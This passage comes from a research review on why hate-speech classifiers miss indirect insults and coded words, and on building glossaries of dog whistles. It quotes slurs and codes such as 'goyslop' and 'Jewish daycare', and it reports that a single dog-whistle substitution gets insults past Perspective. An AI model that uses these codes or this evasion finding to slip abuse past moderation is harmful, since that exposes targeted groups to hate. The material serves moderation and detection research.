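These histories show that word lists become outdated, but not how quickly. Measuring that would require testing a fixed list's recall on posts from each later year, which neither study did.

### How a keyword becomes a shortcut

A trained classifier can in principle recognise insults that are on no list, but its training data is often collected with one. Offensive posts are so rare that annotators reading a random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones, so researchers search for offensive words first. This is why only 220 of the 24,783 Davidson tweets lack a listed word. Of those 220, 49 are offensive or abusive, and they are the only examples in the data from which a classifier can learn to recognise insults without keywords. The data is still in use. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) runs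 one of its experiments on all 24,783 tweets.

The Founta tweets cause a different problem. During training, a model can learn to use any clue that predicts the labels. Among the Founta tweets with a listed word, 83% are offensive or abusive, compared with 8% of those without one. A program that only checked for listed words would therefore label 89% of the tweets correctly. Once a model has learned this rule, few errors remain from which it could learn subtler signs of offensiveness. Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut, because it works on the training data but isn't what makes a text offensive.

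Annotators can strengthen a classifier's reliance on keywords. Founta and colleagues at first gave their crowd workers only brief definitions, and one worker labelled as hateful a cheerful tweet about flourishing after cutting off certain people, which used the N-word in its reclaimed sense. Davidson and colleagues told their annotators not to judge by single words. As a result, keywords are weak predictors of the labels in their data, which includes many harmless uses for a classifier to learn from.

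Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on each of the three collections to classify posts as abusive, offensive or normal. All three models tended to label a post without a keyword as normal, even when it was abusive. They also flagged harmless posts that contained keywords, though less often, and the model trained on the Davidson tweets seldom did. The models also did worse on tweets from other collections. BERT trained on the Founta tweets had a macro-F1 of 0.74 on other Founta tweets and 0.54 on AbuseEval.

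This experiment dates from 2022 and covers only one type of model. Its "implicit" class also includes open abuse that the list missed, so the results for that class don't measure indirect insults alone.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a newer system that the large live-video platform Twitch offers streamers to hold back offensive chat messages. The researchers opened private channels and sent in more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments. On the two datasets of implicit hate, it caught 6% and 7%.

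They then took 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of the group with a slur for the same group. AutoMod blocked all 110. Because the rest of each comment stayed the same, the slur must have triggered the block. It is less clear whether AutoMod's machine learning or a separate block list detected the slur. Twitch appears to use a block list to remove some messages before they reach AutoMod, and outsiders cannot inspect either one.

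Other companies offer classifiers that a website can send its comments to. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these services in 2024. One was Perspective, a free service from Google's sister company Jigsaw that gives each comment scores between 0 and 1. The table shows how much of the hateful text four of the services missed.

| Service | Civil Comments (explicit) | SBIC (implicit, written by people) | ToxiGen (implicit, mostly machine-written) |
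|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 25% | 52% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% | 22% | 36% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28% | 42% | 64% |
| Perspective | 21% | 55% | 75% |

OpenAI's service missed 26% of the hateful posts in Civil Comments and 53% of those in SBIC. Its published miss rate on ToxiGen is 33%, but its published accuracy implies a miss rate of about 54%.

Google had low miss rates, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless Civil Comments. It flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 texts about Jews, although 200 of them were harmless. Here it seems to use the name of the group as a shortcut. When Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a score, they found that the services often relied on words such as "black".

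Perspective's results suggest that the threshold is part of the problem. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but it scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. It flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts, so an operator could lower the threshold and catch more implicit hate before false alarms became a serious problem.

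### Shortcuts in datasets of indirect insults

Training on more indirect insults may not solve the problem, because datasets that contain them have shortcuts of their own. Wiegand and colleagues examined SBIC, then the most recent large dataset with a lot of implicit abuse. It includes jokes from Reddit, most of which consist of a question and a short answer. More than 80% of the posts with this form are abusive, and jokes made up 41% of the implicitly abusive posts they read. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the form of the jokes rather than what makes them insulting.

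A classifier can also guess whether a post is abusive from the groups it names. In SBIC, 94% of the posts that mention Jews are abusive, as are 88% of those that mention Muslims and 67% of those that mention women. Deleting the names would not solve this, because a reference to Hitler or ISIS usually reveals which group the writer means. The style of a post is another clue, because some of the data comes from the Founta collection of tweets, about 14% of which are abusive, and some from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, where posts are longer and grammatical and most are probably abusive.

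Wiegand and colleagues inferred these shortcuts from the data and did not train a classifier to see whether it would use them, but an earlier experiment suggests it probably would. In 2019, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer found that classifiers trained on datasets with much implicit abuse did badly on other datasets, even on explicit abuse. These classifiers did well on implicitly abusive posts from their own dataset by relying on words such as "football", which occurred only in abusive posts because of how the researchers had searched for posts.

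These insults are also hard to detect because the datasets contain so few of them. In the 2,500 posts that Wiegand and colleagues read, insulting comparisons such as "You sing like a dying bird" made up 0.4%, or about ten posts. Sarcasm was equally rare, and dehumanising language made up 1.9%. Yet comparisons are a natural way to insult someone. In a general collection of comparisons, the researchers found that two-thirds of the negative ones about people were abusive, and about three-quarters of those were implicit.

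They consider it risky to merge datasets to get more examples, because each source has its own style and proportion of abuse. They recommend adding harmless posts with the same group names and forms, so that these stop predicting the label. Yin and Zubiaga's results are slightly more favourable to merging. They trained BERT on two collections and tested it on the third, so it could not benefit from the style of its training sources. Macro-F1 was 0.03 higher on AbuseEval and 0.01 higher on the Founta tweets than with the better of the two collections alone, but slightly lower on the Davidson tweets. The gain was mostly on abuse in general and less on implicit expressions.

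### New words and word pieces

A trained classifier has a fixed vocabulary, which for BERT is about 30,000 words and pieces of words. The vocabulary includes common words whole, but the software has to cut a new word into pieces, so "goyslop" might become "go", "ys" and "lop". The model starts from numbers it learned for these pieces in other words, where they had nothing to do with Jews or food. Splitting does not always destroy the meaning. If the cut in "covidiot" leaves "idiot" whole, that piece is a useful clue.

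*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) includes a test that suggests classifiers depend heavily on familiar parts. The researchers inserted several hundred entries from Wikipedia's list of ethnic slurs into harmless sentences, such as "It seems this ___ forgot his lunch today", and counted how often each of two classifiers labelled the result toxic. The classifiers were based on RoBERTa and DistilBERT, both relatives of BERT, and were trained on ToxiGen. The paper reports using 60 sentences, but every score is a multiple of 2%, which would fit 50.

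Both classifiers flagged the N-word, DistilBERT in 98% of the sentences and RoBERTa in 92%. Most of the other entries were never flagged by either classifier. DistilBERT flagged one slur for Asians in 94% of the sentences, while RoBERTa never flagged it. The exceptions tend to contain a familiar term. RoBERTa flagged "Ukro-Nazi" in 88% of the sentences but never flagged "ukrop", the Russian word for dill, which is also a slur for Ukrainians. Four phrases that combine the N-word with another word were each flagged by both classifiers in at least 86% of the sentences.

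Some of the zeros are correct answers. Wikipedia's list includes "Apple" and "Ann", which, as Zhao and colleagues point out, can also refer to a fruit and a person, so an average over the whole list would understate the classifiers' ability. This explanation does not apply to the zeros for words that have no everyday meaning in English.

The test is also weak evidence about new words. Many of the slurs are decades old, and many come from other languages. The classifiers may have failed because ToxiGen contains few of these slurs, whether or not the software split them.

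Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested new words more directly. They used 341 pairs of sentences in which the second sentence replaces an ordinary word with a term collected between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". The meaning stays the same, so a reliable detector should give both sentences the same label. Four RoBERTa classifiers changed the label in 3.5% to 6.5% of the pairs, and Perspective did so in 2.9%. Across all the models in the study, words built from parts of older ones caused more changes than new phrases or new senses did, as one would expect if splitting were the cause.

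But these were general new words, and few were insults. A classifier that ignored an unfamiliar word would also leave its classification unchanged, but it would miss any sentence in which that word was the insult. Splitting is a plausible cause of missed slurs, but neither test isolates its effect.

### Missing cultural knowledge

"Cosmopolitan" is a common word, so a classifier is likely to have it whole. The difficulty is that some antisemites use it to mean "Jewish". Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether Perspective picks up such meanings. Their method had three steps:

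1. They took 237 hateful sentences with a gap where the name of a group belongs, in the manner of "I hate ___".
2. They filled each gap with the ordinary name of a group, with a slur for it, or with a dog whistle for it. This produced 7,665 sentences with racist, antisemitic or transphobic terms.
3. They sent the sentences to Perspective and compared the average scores.

For all three kinds of prejudice, the sentences with dog whistles got lower scores than the others for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity. Changing one word can therefore get an insult past Perspective that it would otherwise catch.

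On average, Perspective gave sentences with slurs lower toxicity scores than the same sentences with neutral group names, and the difference was largest for antisemitic slurs. The N-word was an exception, as sentences containing it almost always scored higher than those with "Black people". Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective does not recognise some of the other slurs as names for groups. Zhao and colleagues' classifiers similarly recognised one notorious slur but missed many others.

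The lower scores for dog whistles are partly correct. Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, and a reader who doesn't know the code would probably object less to hatred of cosmopolitans than to hatred of Jews. A platform that wants to protect the target needs to estimate instead how the comment looks to people who know the code.

The result is also from 2023, and Jigsaw may have changed Perspective since. Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective a year later without using dog whistles, and it still missed more than half of the implicit hate in both of their implicit datasets.

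Some insults require several pieces of knowledge to understand. Wiegand and colleagues give the example "I live in Ethiopia. Happy new year 1219!" The reader has to know that the Ethiopian calendar runs some years behind the Western one, see that 1219 exaggerates the gap, and conclude that the writer is calling the country medieval. Wiegand and colleagues argue that a classifier could learn to spot insulting comparisons or calls for violence from enough examples, but not remarks like this one, jokes, sarcasm or rhetorical questions. These harder types made up about 27% of the posts they read. They could not classify another 24%, often because the insult depended on a missing picture or link.

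They did not test this claim, and their paper predates today's large language models, which were trained on far more text about calendars and stereotypes. But large models can still lack the relevant knowledge. In *ToxiFrench* (2025), GPT-4o-mini interpreted "Suédois" in a forum post as meaning Swedes, although some French internet users use the word sarcastically for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent.

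### The same words in another setting

Most classifiers receive only the text of a post. If the same words are an insult in one setting and harmless in another, such a classifier must get one of them wrong, however well it was trained. Examples include "Kim yeosa" and the Hausa word *aboki*, "friend", which some Nigerians use to belittle northerners.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines this problem for reclaimed slurs. Annotators decided whether they would report a tweet if its author belonged to the targeted group, and whether they would if not. In a statistical model of their decisions, the author's membership was the feature used most often, although it mattered more for some slurs than others. Perspective gives the tweet the same score in either case because it has no information about the author. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which collects queer slang, found that classifiers are especially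 prone to false alarms on reclaimed slurs but also flag other harmless queer expressions.

People who quote an insult to condemn it face the same risk. Wiegand and colleagues looked at 50 tweets containing the claim that homosexuality is unnatural, and 76% of them reported the claim while clearly opposing it. Twitch's rules allow sensitive words in an empowering context, but its AutoMod filter does not seem to apply this exception. Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest one. The rate would probably be lower in real chat, since the researchers picked phrases likely to trigger the filter.

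They also checked whether AutoMod takes other messages into account. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones. This is consistent with a system that judges every message separately, but the harmless messages were not replies to the hateful ones, so the test is weak evidence of how AutoMod handles a real conversation.

People need context to judge some posts, but giving classifiers more context does not always help. Parent and colleagues describe a tweet that congratulates a woman on her "Great Gun Control!" and steady hand. The tweet appears to come from a longer exchange, and without the rest, their five annotators could not agree on whether it attacked a group, attacked someone else or was harmless. Yet Wiegand and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which classifiers did worse when they also received the neighbouring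 posts.

### Changes in language after training

A classifier's parameters stay fixed after training, while people keep coining insults. *HALTT* (2026) cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on posts from long before or after their training data. Newer evidence also supports this but is harder to interpret.

Bokaei and colleagues tested a Persian classifier on tweets from different years. Its macro-F1 was above 0.88 for tweets from 2020 to 2022, close in time to its training data, but only between the mid-0.50s and mid-0.60s for tweets from 2013 to 2015. This shows that a classifier trained on recent tweets performs much worse on old ones. It doesn't show how well the classifier would perform on next year's tweets, which is what an operator needs to know. Training on tweets from all the years made the results more even. Training on a single year gave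 worse results overall, probably because there were too few examples.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues scored 20 models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. On later posts, most models were worse at identifying hateful content and better at identifying harmless content. The researchers suggest that the models had seen more of the older senses of words, such as "gammon" for ham, and so missed the newer ones. Language changing after the models were trained cannot explain the decline, though, because every model with a known cut-off date had training data from 2021 or later. The trained classifiers also did not decline steadily. Perspective's F1 on hateful posts was 0.49 in 2017, 0.35 in 2018, 0.51 in 2021 and 0.44 in 2022.

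There is also a simpler explanation for much of the decline. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post in any year. If it called every post harmless, its F1 on harmless posts depends only on how many of them were harmless:

F1 = 2 × share harmless / (1 + share harmless)

Its F1 was 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, so the share of hateful posts must have fallen from about 50% to about 29%. That drop alone lowers F1 on hateful posts. A classifier that always finds 60% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones would have an F1 on hateful posts of 0.67 in the 2017 mixture and 0.57 in the 2022 mixture, although neither the classifier nor the language had changed. To measure how quickly a classifier becomes outdated, researchers would have to keep it fixed, test it on posts written after its training, and hold the share of offensive posts constant.

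## Finding new insulting expressions

Moderators and researchers can collect new insults in a glossary, which then supplies entries for word lists and search terms for training examples. Building one takes four steps:

1. Gather candidates, which are expressions that might be insulting.
2. Ask people who know the community whether they are.
3. Write a definition of each expression that passes, and check it against real posts.
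4. Record the expression's harmless senses, so that a detector can learn to leave them alone.

So far, software has been much better at explaining a coded word that someone points out than at finding one in the first place.

### Reports from people who know the expression

The most convenient sources of new expressions are people who have already met them, such as users who report posts or organisations that monitor extremists, because they can often explain the expressions too. ADL's entry on "Jewish daycare", for example, explains the code and lists a variant, "Jew daycare". Researchers can also ask for expressions directly. AfriHate, a dataset in African languages, did this by gathering keywords from influencers' followers.

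The roughly 1,000 keywords that Benzoni searched for took his organisation years to develop. He also recommends watching how words spread between sites. Some regulars on 4chan's politics board also post on X, so researchers could follow the accounts that carry words from one to the other. He would treat a sudden rise of an old forum word on a mainstream platform as an early warning, an alert that would have picked out "gorillion" in October 2023. Benzoni did not test how many harmless words would also trigger it, and new slang often becomes popular suddenly.

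Most coinages never spread beyond the message board where they start. A glossary that accepted all of them would fill up with words that hardly anyone uses, so it makes sense to add a word only after a minimum number of different people have used it. The drawback is that words enter the glossary later.

### Candidates from dictionaries

Dictionaries of abuse supply thousands of candidate expressions. *HALTT*, a study from November 2026, combined nine of them. The largest, Abusive Words, has 8,478 entries, and the smallest, Weaponized Words, has 233. The nine dictionaries have 30,062 entries in total, but many overlap, and 21,263 remained after merging.

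The researchers wanted words that have changed between harmless and insulting over time and still have both senses, like "snowflake". They reduced the list in stages:

| Stage | What a word needed to stay on the list | Words left |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | An entry in at least one of the nine dictionaries | 21,263 |
| Cleaning | At least four letters, a singular form and a structured entry in Wiktionary, the online dictionary | 6,696 |
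| Senses and frequency | A derogatory and a neutral sense, no more than 30 senses, at least four uses in both old newspapers and modern posts, and no more than 100,000 uses in total | 2,503 |
| Reading definitions | A small language model finds both an offensive and a harmless sense | 522 |
| Comparing periods | Two larger models consider it offensive in one period but not the other | 23 |
| Reading by hand | The researchers confirm the change in sample texts | 19 |

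The newspapers are American and date from 1770 to 1964, while the posts date from 2001 to 2024. In the fourth stage, the researchers gave the model a word's definitions but not the word itself, because language models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive.

To compare the periods, the researchers told each model to judge the words first as a linguist from the early 20th century and then as a modern one. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their words, and runs of different models shared about 5%. Because the answers were so unstable, they ran each model ten times and pooled its answers, which gave 48 words for one model and 36 for the other. They kept the 23 words that were in both pools.

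As a check, they followed five words they already knew to be good examples, including "snowflake" and "karen", and all five passed every stage. But the prompt for the early 20th-century linguist gave "snowflake" as an example of a word that was not offensive, so its passing is weak evidence of how well the models judge words that their prompts don't mention.

The filter discards many words that would be useful for a detector. "Goyslop" could not pass the third stage, because newspapers printed before 1965 do not contain it. The same rule removes nearly every recent coinage. The length rule removes "goy", and the Wiktionary rule removes words that its volunteers have not yet described. The filter also removes slurs that never had a harmless sense, although a detector needs them.

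The fourth stage is harder to justify even for *HALTT*'s own purpose. According to Wiktionary's labels, all 2,503 words that reached it already had both a derogatory and a neutral sense, but the model rejected 1,981 of them. When the researchers added two worked examples and some quotations to the prompt, it kept 2,427. They considered that too many, so they used the stricter version. They read a sample of the results but did not measure how many suitable words they had lost.

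The 19 words could serve as a small test of whether a detector can tell two senses of a word apart. The list of 2,503 would be a better starting point for a glossary.

### Searching from a known code word

Researchers have to search posts to find expressions that no dictionary contains. Early methods started from a known code word and used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software calculates for each word from the words that appear near it. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, so the distance between two embeddings shows roughly how differently people use the two words.

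Magu and Luo (2018), in *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks*, applied this to "Operation Google". In late 2016, after Google announced tools for moderating abuse, users of 4chan agreed to replace the names of groups with innocent words. "Google" stood for Black people, "Skype" for Jews and "Skittle" for Muslims. The researchers knew the whole code but pretended to know only "Skype", and then tried to recover the rest:

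1. They picked out by hand 850 hateful tweets that used "Skype" to mean Jews.
2. They kept only the nouns, because the code words replaced nouns. They also removed words that were openly negative, very general, very specific or directly connected with Jews.
3. They looked up the embedding of each remaining word in a model trained on news articles. In the news, "Google" and "Skittle" rarely appear alongside the vocabulary of hatred, so their embeddings are far from those of the words around them in these tweets.
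4. They linked words that occurred in the same tweet, recorded the distance between their embeddings, and ranked highest the words with strong links to other well-connected words.

The method ranked "Google" first, "Skittle" second, "Yahoo" third and "car salesman", the code for liberals, fourth. Ranking words by frequency alone would have put "car salesman" 232nd. The method worked less well for "butterfly", the code for gay people, which rose from 459th to 215th.

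Three code words, "fishbucket", "leppo" and "Durden", received no rank because the news model had no embeddings for them. The method could find a familiar word with a new sense, but not a word that was missing from the news. Operation Google was also an easy case because its supporters often put several code words in one tweet, whereas slurs that arise separately may never appear together.

### FETCH! and EarShot

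*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger test of such searches. In this test, called FETCH!, a system receives a collection of posts and a few known dog whistles, and has to find other dog whistles in the same posts. There are three collections:

- **Reddit:** 16,000 posts from 45 forums on controversial subjects. GPT-4 had identified a dog whistle in every post.
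- **Gab:** about 300,000 posts from a social network popular with the far right.
- **Twitter:** 7 million English tweets from 2017 to 2022, of which 1 million contain a known dog whistle.

For Gab and Twitter, the correct answers come from the glossary of about 340 dog whistles that Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled, and for Reddit they come from a separate list of 298. In each collection, the researchers gave the system 20% of the dog whistles that occur there and held back the other 80% for it to find, with the same mix of single words and longer phrases in both parts.

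Sasse and colleagues describe the Twitter collection as the realistic one, but it is easier than an ordinary feed. They found the million tweets by searching for dog whistles, so one tweet in seven contains a dog whistle. The glossary includes "Google", "butterfly" and "welfare", and many of those tweets probably use such words in their ordinary senses.

The researchers also built a system of their own, EarShot, which compares whole posts instead of single words:

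1. A language model turns each post into a row of numbers that represents its overall meaning.
2. For every post that contains one of the known dog whistles, EarShot looks up the other post with the most similar numbers.
3. EarShot then extracts candidates from these similar posts in one of two ways. It can give them to a large language model, with an explanation of what a dog whistle is, and ask for a list. Or it can keep only the posts that a hate speech classifier or a language model flags, and use a keyword extractor, a program that picks out a text's most important words.

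The table compares both methods with a search for the nearest word embeddings. For each, it shows the version with the best F0.5, a score like F1 that gives more weight to precision. Sasse and colleagues chose F0.5 because every wrong suggestion takes up a human reviewer's time. The last column is an estimate, the number of dog whistles found divided by the precision.

| Posts | Method | Precision | Recall | Suggestions to review |
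|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Word embeddings | 5.5% | 8.4% | 360 |
| Reddit | EarShot with keyword extractor | 15% | 13% | 220 |
| Reddit | EarShot with large language model | 20% | 56% | 660 |
| Gab | Word embeddings | 1.6% | 4.1% | 610 |
| Gab | EarShot with keyword extractor | 15% | 1.6% | 30 |
| Gab | EarShot with large language model | 3.0% | 14% | 1,100 |
| Twitter | Word embeddings | 3.0% | 1.5% | 70 |
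| Twitter | EarShot with keyword extractor | 10% | 1.5% | 20 |
| Twitter | EarShot with large language model | 0.9% | 60% | 8,700 |

The Gab figures warrant some caution. The paper reports that 77 of the known dog whistles occur in the Gab posts, which would leave about 62 to find, but its recall figures are only correct if there were 243 to find.

Sasse and colleagues also tried models related to BERT, which suggested words to fill the gap where a known dog whistle had been. Their precision never exceeded 2%. Most could suggest only single tokens from their fixed vocabulary, so they could not suggest longer phrases.

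### What the Twitter results mean for a reviewer

The recall figures for Twitter are consistent with a total of 136 dog whistles. With the keyword extractor, EarShot found two of them in about 20 suggestions. At one minute per suggestion, a reviewer would finish in about 20 minutes but miss the other 134.

With the large language model, EarShot found 82 dog whistles, but its list had about 8,700 suggestions and would take 145 hours to review. That is about 106 minutes of review for each dog whistle found, compared with 10 minutes for the short list.

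The short list scores higher on F0.5, at 4.6% to the long list's 1.2%, but it is nearly useless to a moderator. The dog whistles that Sasse and colleagues report from it are "illegal aliens" and "illegal immigrants", which anyone who moderates political discussion will already know. The long list contains far more information, but a reviewer would need a way to read the best suggestions first. Sorting them by how many different people use each expression would be an easy way to start. Sasse and colleagues did not test such a ranking, though they suggest combining several models and cleaning up the output.

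The true precision is somewhat higher than the table shows, because a real dog whistle that is missing from the glossary counts as an error. When the researchers read EarShot's suggestions, they found "zogbots", a word for people who supposedly obey a Jewish-controlled government. They also found "Wakanda", the fictional African country in the film *Black Panther*, in posts that used it to insult Black people. Other finds are less convincing. The researchers list "brainwashing" as a new dog whistle, but one of their examples is a complaint about state schools that uses the word in its ordinary sense. The short Twitter list contained no new dog whistles.

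EarShot did much better on Reddit, where a reviewer could find 134 dog whistles in about 11 hours. One reason is that every post contained a dog whistle. Another is that GPT-4 had selected the posts, so the collection leaves out dog whistles that GPT-4 could not recognise, which are probably hard for other language models too.

EarShot used small language models from 2023 and 2024, and current models would probably make fewer bad suggestions. Llama 2, one of the three models it used, scored zero for both precision and recall on Twitter. Sasse and colleagues attribute this to too many suggestions, but that would reduce precision, not recall, so a technical fault seems more likely. All three models may also have been trained on the glossary, which would have made the test easier.

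### What these searches miss

No system in the study found a dog whistle written as an emoji, such as the "OK" hand sign or a glass of milk, both of which white supremacists use. The systems also missed phrases that have many ordinary uses, such as "Federal Reserve" and "Willie Horton".

Recent expressions were difficult too. The systems missed "jogger", which racists began to use for Black people in 2020 after white men killed Ahmaud Arbery while he was jogging. They mostly found older, well-known dog whistles, although on Reddit EarShot found a few newer ones, such as "genderist". This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding new expressions, and results on FETCH! may understate it because most of the dog whistles it holds back are not new. A recall of 60% on expressions already in a glossary doesn't show how many future coinages the same system would find.

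The keyword version's filter will also discard many of the posts the search is meant to find, because it relies on a hate speech classifier, and such classifiers tend to miss dog whistles. On Gab, this version mainly returned open slurs, while the older embedding method found subtler expressions, including "Baltimore", which some users mention to disparage Black people.

Benzoni argues that moderation software based on embeddings cannot catch a word like "goyslop", because wellness creators use it in ordinary talk about food. EarShot compares whole posts, so it would probably have the same problem. If all the known dog whistles come from openly antisemitic posts, the most similar posts will be openly antisemitic too, and the cookery videos will rank far below them. Benzoni did not test this, and the result would depend on which posts the search started from.

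In *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech emergence*, Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for finding new coded antisemitic expressions on extremist social media. Two members of that team helped develop a newer tool, presented in the journal Digital Hate Review in September 2026, which suggests new vocabulary and leaves the judgement to people.

Even a perfect search for vocabulary would miss many indirect insults. The journal describes a study of 304 reader comments that equated Israel's actions with Nazism. Only one did so explicitly, while the others used codes, irony, analogies and visual cues. A tool could list the codes, but finding the ironic remarks requires examples of whole sentences.

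### Asking people who know the community

Reviewers waste less time if the candidates come from a place where coded words are common. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums: Stormfront, for white supremacists, and Incels, for the misogynist movement of that name. This study is separate from the similarly titled one on reclaimed slurs.

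Their software placed users and words in the same numerical space, divided the users into groups, and chose the words closest to the centre of each group. It considered only words that more than 20 people had used. The researchers kept ordinary English words in the search because any of them might be a dog whistle. They took the top 3,050 candidates from each forum. The software ignored anything not made of letters, so it could not have found a number code such as "1488" or the triple parentheses around Jewish names.

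Doctoral researchers in sociology who specialise in these groups then judged the candidates, with ten example posts for each word. They decided whether seeing someone use the word in a neutral place, such as Twitter, would make them think it more likely that the person belonged to the community. Henderson and McCready's model of dog whistles calculates this change in probability. The experts had instructions to accept borderline words.

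The experts in *IYKYK* accepted 1,401 words from Incels, or 46% of the candidates, and 399 from Stormfront, or 13%. A reviewer would therefore check about two candidates for each accepted word on Incels and eight on Stormfront, compared with 106 on the long Twitter list. The comparison favors *IYKYK* because its experts accepted all kinds of in-group vocabulary, not only insults. Their examples of valid words include "clavicles" and "hyoid", which are names of bones. Someone building a glossary of insults would also have to check whether each accepted word demeans anyone, and whom.

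Asking that second question also protects people who use coded language for good reasons. Sasse and colleagues warn that searching for hidden meanings can expose codes used by activists and marginalised groups. They add that their system reflects American culture and may wrongly flag harmless words elsewhere. A reviewer from the relevant community is more likely to notice either mistake.

In a trial with 50 words from each forum, the experts agreed well with one of the researchers (kappas of 0.76 and 0.79). A single expert then judged all the words from each forum. A second opinion on at least the borderline words would have been useful, since the definition of in-group language is partly subjective.

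Incels users build many of their words from a few parts. Of the 1,401 accepted words, 570 contain "pill", "mog", "maxx", "cel", "chad", "cuck" or "oid". Another study counted more than 1,500 words ending in "-cel", such as "tallcel" for a tall incel. A glossary should list word parts like these as well as whole words, so that software can suggest new compounds as they appear. People still have to check the suggestions, because ordinary words such as "pillow" and "asteroid" also contain "pill" and "oid".

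### Can a language model replace the experts?

de Kock and colleagues gave the same candidates to seven large language models. Llama 3.3 did best, with an F1 of 0.800 on Incels and 0.644 on Stormfront. The difference makes Stormfront look like the model's failure, but F1 depends on how many of the candidates are valid. A program that accepted every candidate would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of valid words:

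F1 on Incels = 2 × 0.459 × 1 / (0.459 + 1) = 0.63

F1 on Stormfront = 2 × 0.131 × 1 / (0.131 + 1) = 0.23

The model therefore scored 0.17 higher than this simple rule on Incels and 0.41 higher on Stormfront. Its Incels score also depended partly on the common word parts. When the researchers left out the 570 words that contain them, the best score fell to 0.71.

Full instructions, which named the forum and gave examples of valid and invalid words, raised F1 by about 0.10 on both forums compared with a one-sentence definition of in-group language. The Stormfront instructions reused examples from Incels, such as "foids", an insulting word for women. Examples from Stormfront itself might have helped the model more.

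Adding posts that contained the word did not consistently improve F1. Most models accepted more of the valid words but also more of the invalid ones. A model that misses few valid words could still be useful for a first pass, removing the obvious rejects so that experts have fewer candidates to read. The scores are too low for a model to make the final decision, at least with the models from 2024 and earlier that de Kock and colleagues tested.

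### Writing the definitions

Language models are more useful once people have confirmed that a word belongs to the community. De Kock and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to define 300 confirmed words from each forum, and experts graded the answers. For the Incels forum, the model defined 44.7% of the words correctly when it received only the word and a general explanation of the task, and 90.3% when it received full instructions and ten posts that used the word.

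The posts account for only part of the improvement, because the first prompt also left out the forum's name and ideology. But they made a large difference even when the model already had that information. On Incels, one post helped only a little, but ten helped a lot.

On Stormfront, the model got 73.5% right with ten posts, hardly more than with one. The researchers suggest that Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols. For example, "KLASP" stands for "Klannish Loyalty, a Sacred Principle". A reader could tell from ten posts ending with "KLASP" that it is a way of signing off, but would have to look up or ask what the letters mean.

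The choice of posts also matters. "Apache" is a transphobic joke about people who identify as attack helicopters, but all ten posts selected for it were about real helicopters. Anyone preparing such a prompt should read the posts first and include some in which the word's ordinary sense doesn't fit.

Wrong definitions can be dangerous. The model translated "roping" as forming romantic relationships, when Incels users mean suicide, and a moderator who trusted that translation could overlook someone who needed help. The model also sometimes connected "-cel" with excelling at something. Although 90.3% of the 300 Incels definitions were fully correct, about 29 were not, so people who know the forum should check each one before it enters the glossary.

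Forum posts can also improve a classifier without a glossary. De Kock and colleagues took a multilingual relative of BERT and trained it further on about 9 million posts each from Stormfront and Incels. The model learned by predicting hidden words, so the posts needed no labels. They then trained it on labelled examples of hate speech. Stormfront posts raised macro-F1 on hatred of immigrants from 0.770 to 0.781, and Incels posts raised it on hatred of women from 0.788 to 0.799. Neither forum's posts improved results on the other's target. The gains were larger, up to 0.052, for judging how radical a text was.

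### What a glossary entry should contain

*HALTT* stores each word as a list of senses. Every sense has a definition, a part of speech, labels such as "derogatory" or "slang", and dated quotations where Wiktionary provides them. "Snowflake" has six harmless senses, including an ice crystal and a garden plant, and three derogatory ones, including a person who takes offence too easily. The lexicon's 19 words have 73 harmless senses and 44 derogatory ones.

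A glossary for building detectors needs some further information, such as who uses the expression and whom it targets. An entry for ADL's example could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Expression and variants | "Jew daycare", "Jewish daycare" |
| Language and users | English; antisemites on X and 4chan |
| Insulting sense | An employer of women, which supposedly gives them pointless work to keep them from having children |
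| Target | Jews and working women |
| Other hostile uses | General claims about Jewish control; white-supremacist rhetoric |
| Harmless sense | A nursery run by a Jewish organisation |
| Example posts | Several for each sense, with dates and the surrounding conversation |
| Dates | Gained popularity in 2025; date of the last review |
| Evidence | ADL's entry; the reviewers' judgements and how sure they were |

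The separate field for other hostile uses matters because ADL found that some people use the phrase without referring to women. An annotator with only the main definition might label those posts as harmless. The harmless sense also needs examples, so that a classifier trained from the glossary does not learn to treat every use of the phrase as offensive.

Example posts also help catch mistakes in the glossary. *HALTT* defines "knacker" as a buyer of worn-out horses and as an insult for a coarse person. But its word-frequency table has no figure for "knacker", only one for "knocker", with 3,378 uses in the old newspapers and four in the modern posts. A few example sentences stored next to the count would show which word the researchers had found.

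## Collecting or writing example sentences

A trained classifier learns from whole sentences, so developers need example sentences as well as a glossary. They can search real posts for local words or for people's reactions to insults, pay people to write sentences, or have a language model write them. Each method has drawbacks and misses some insults.

| Method | What it captures | What it costs | What it distorts |
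|---|---|---|---|
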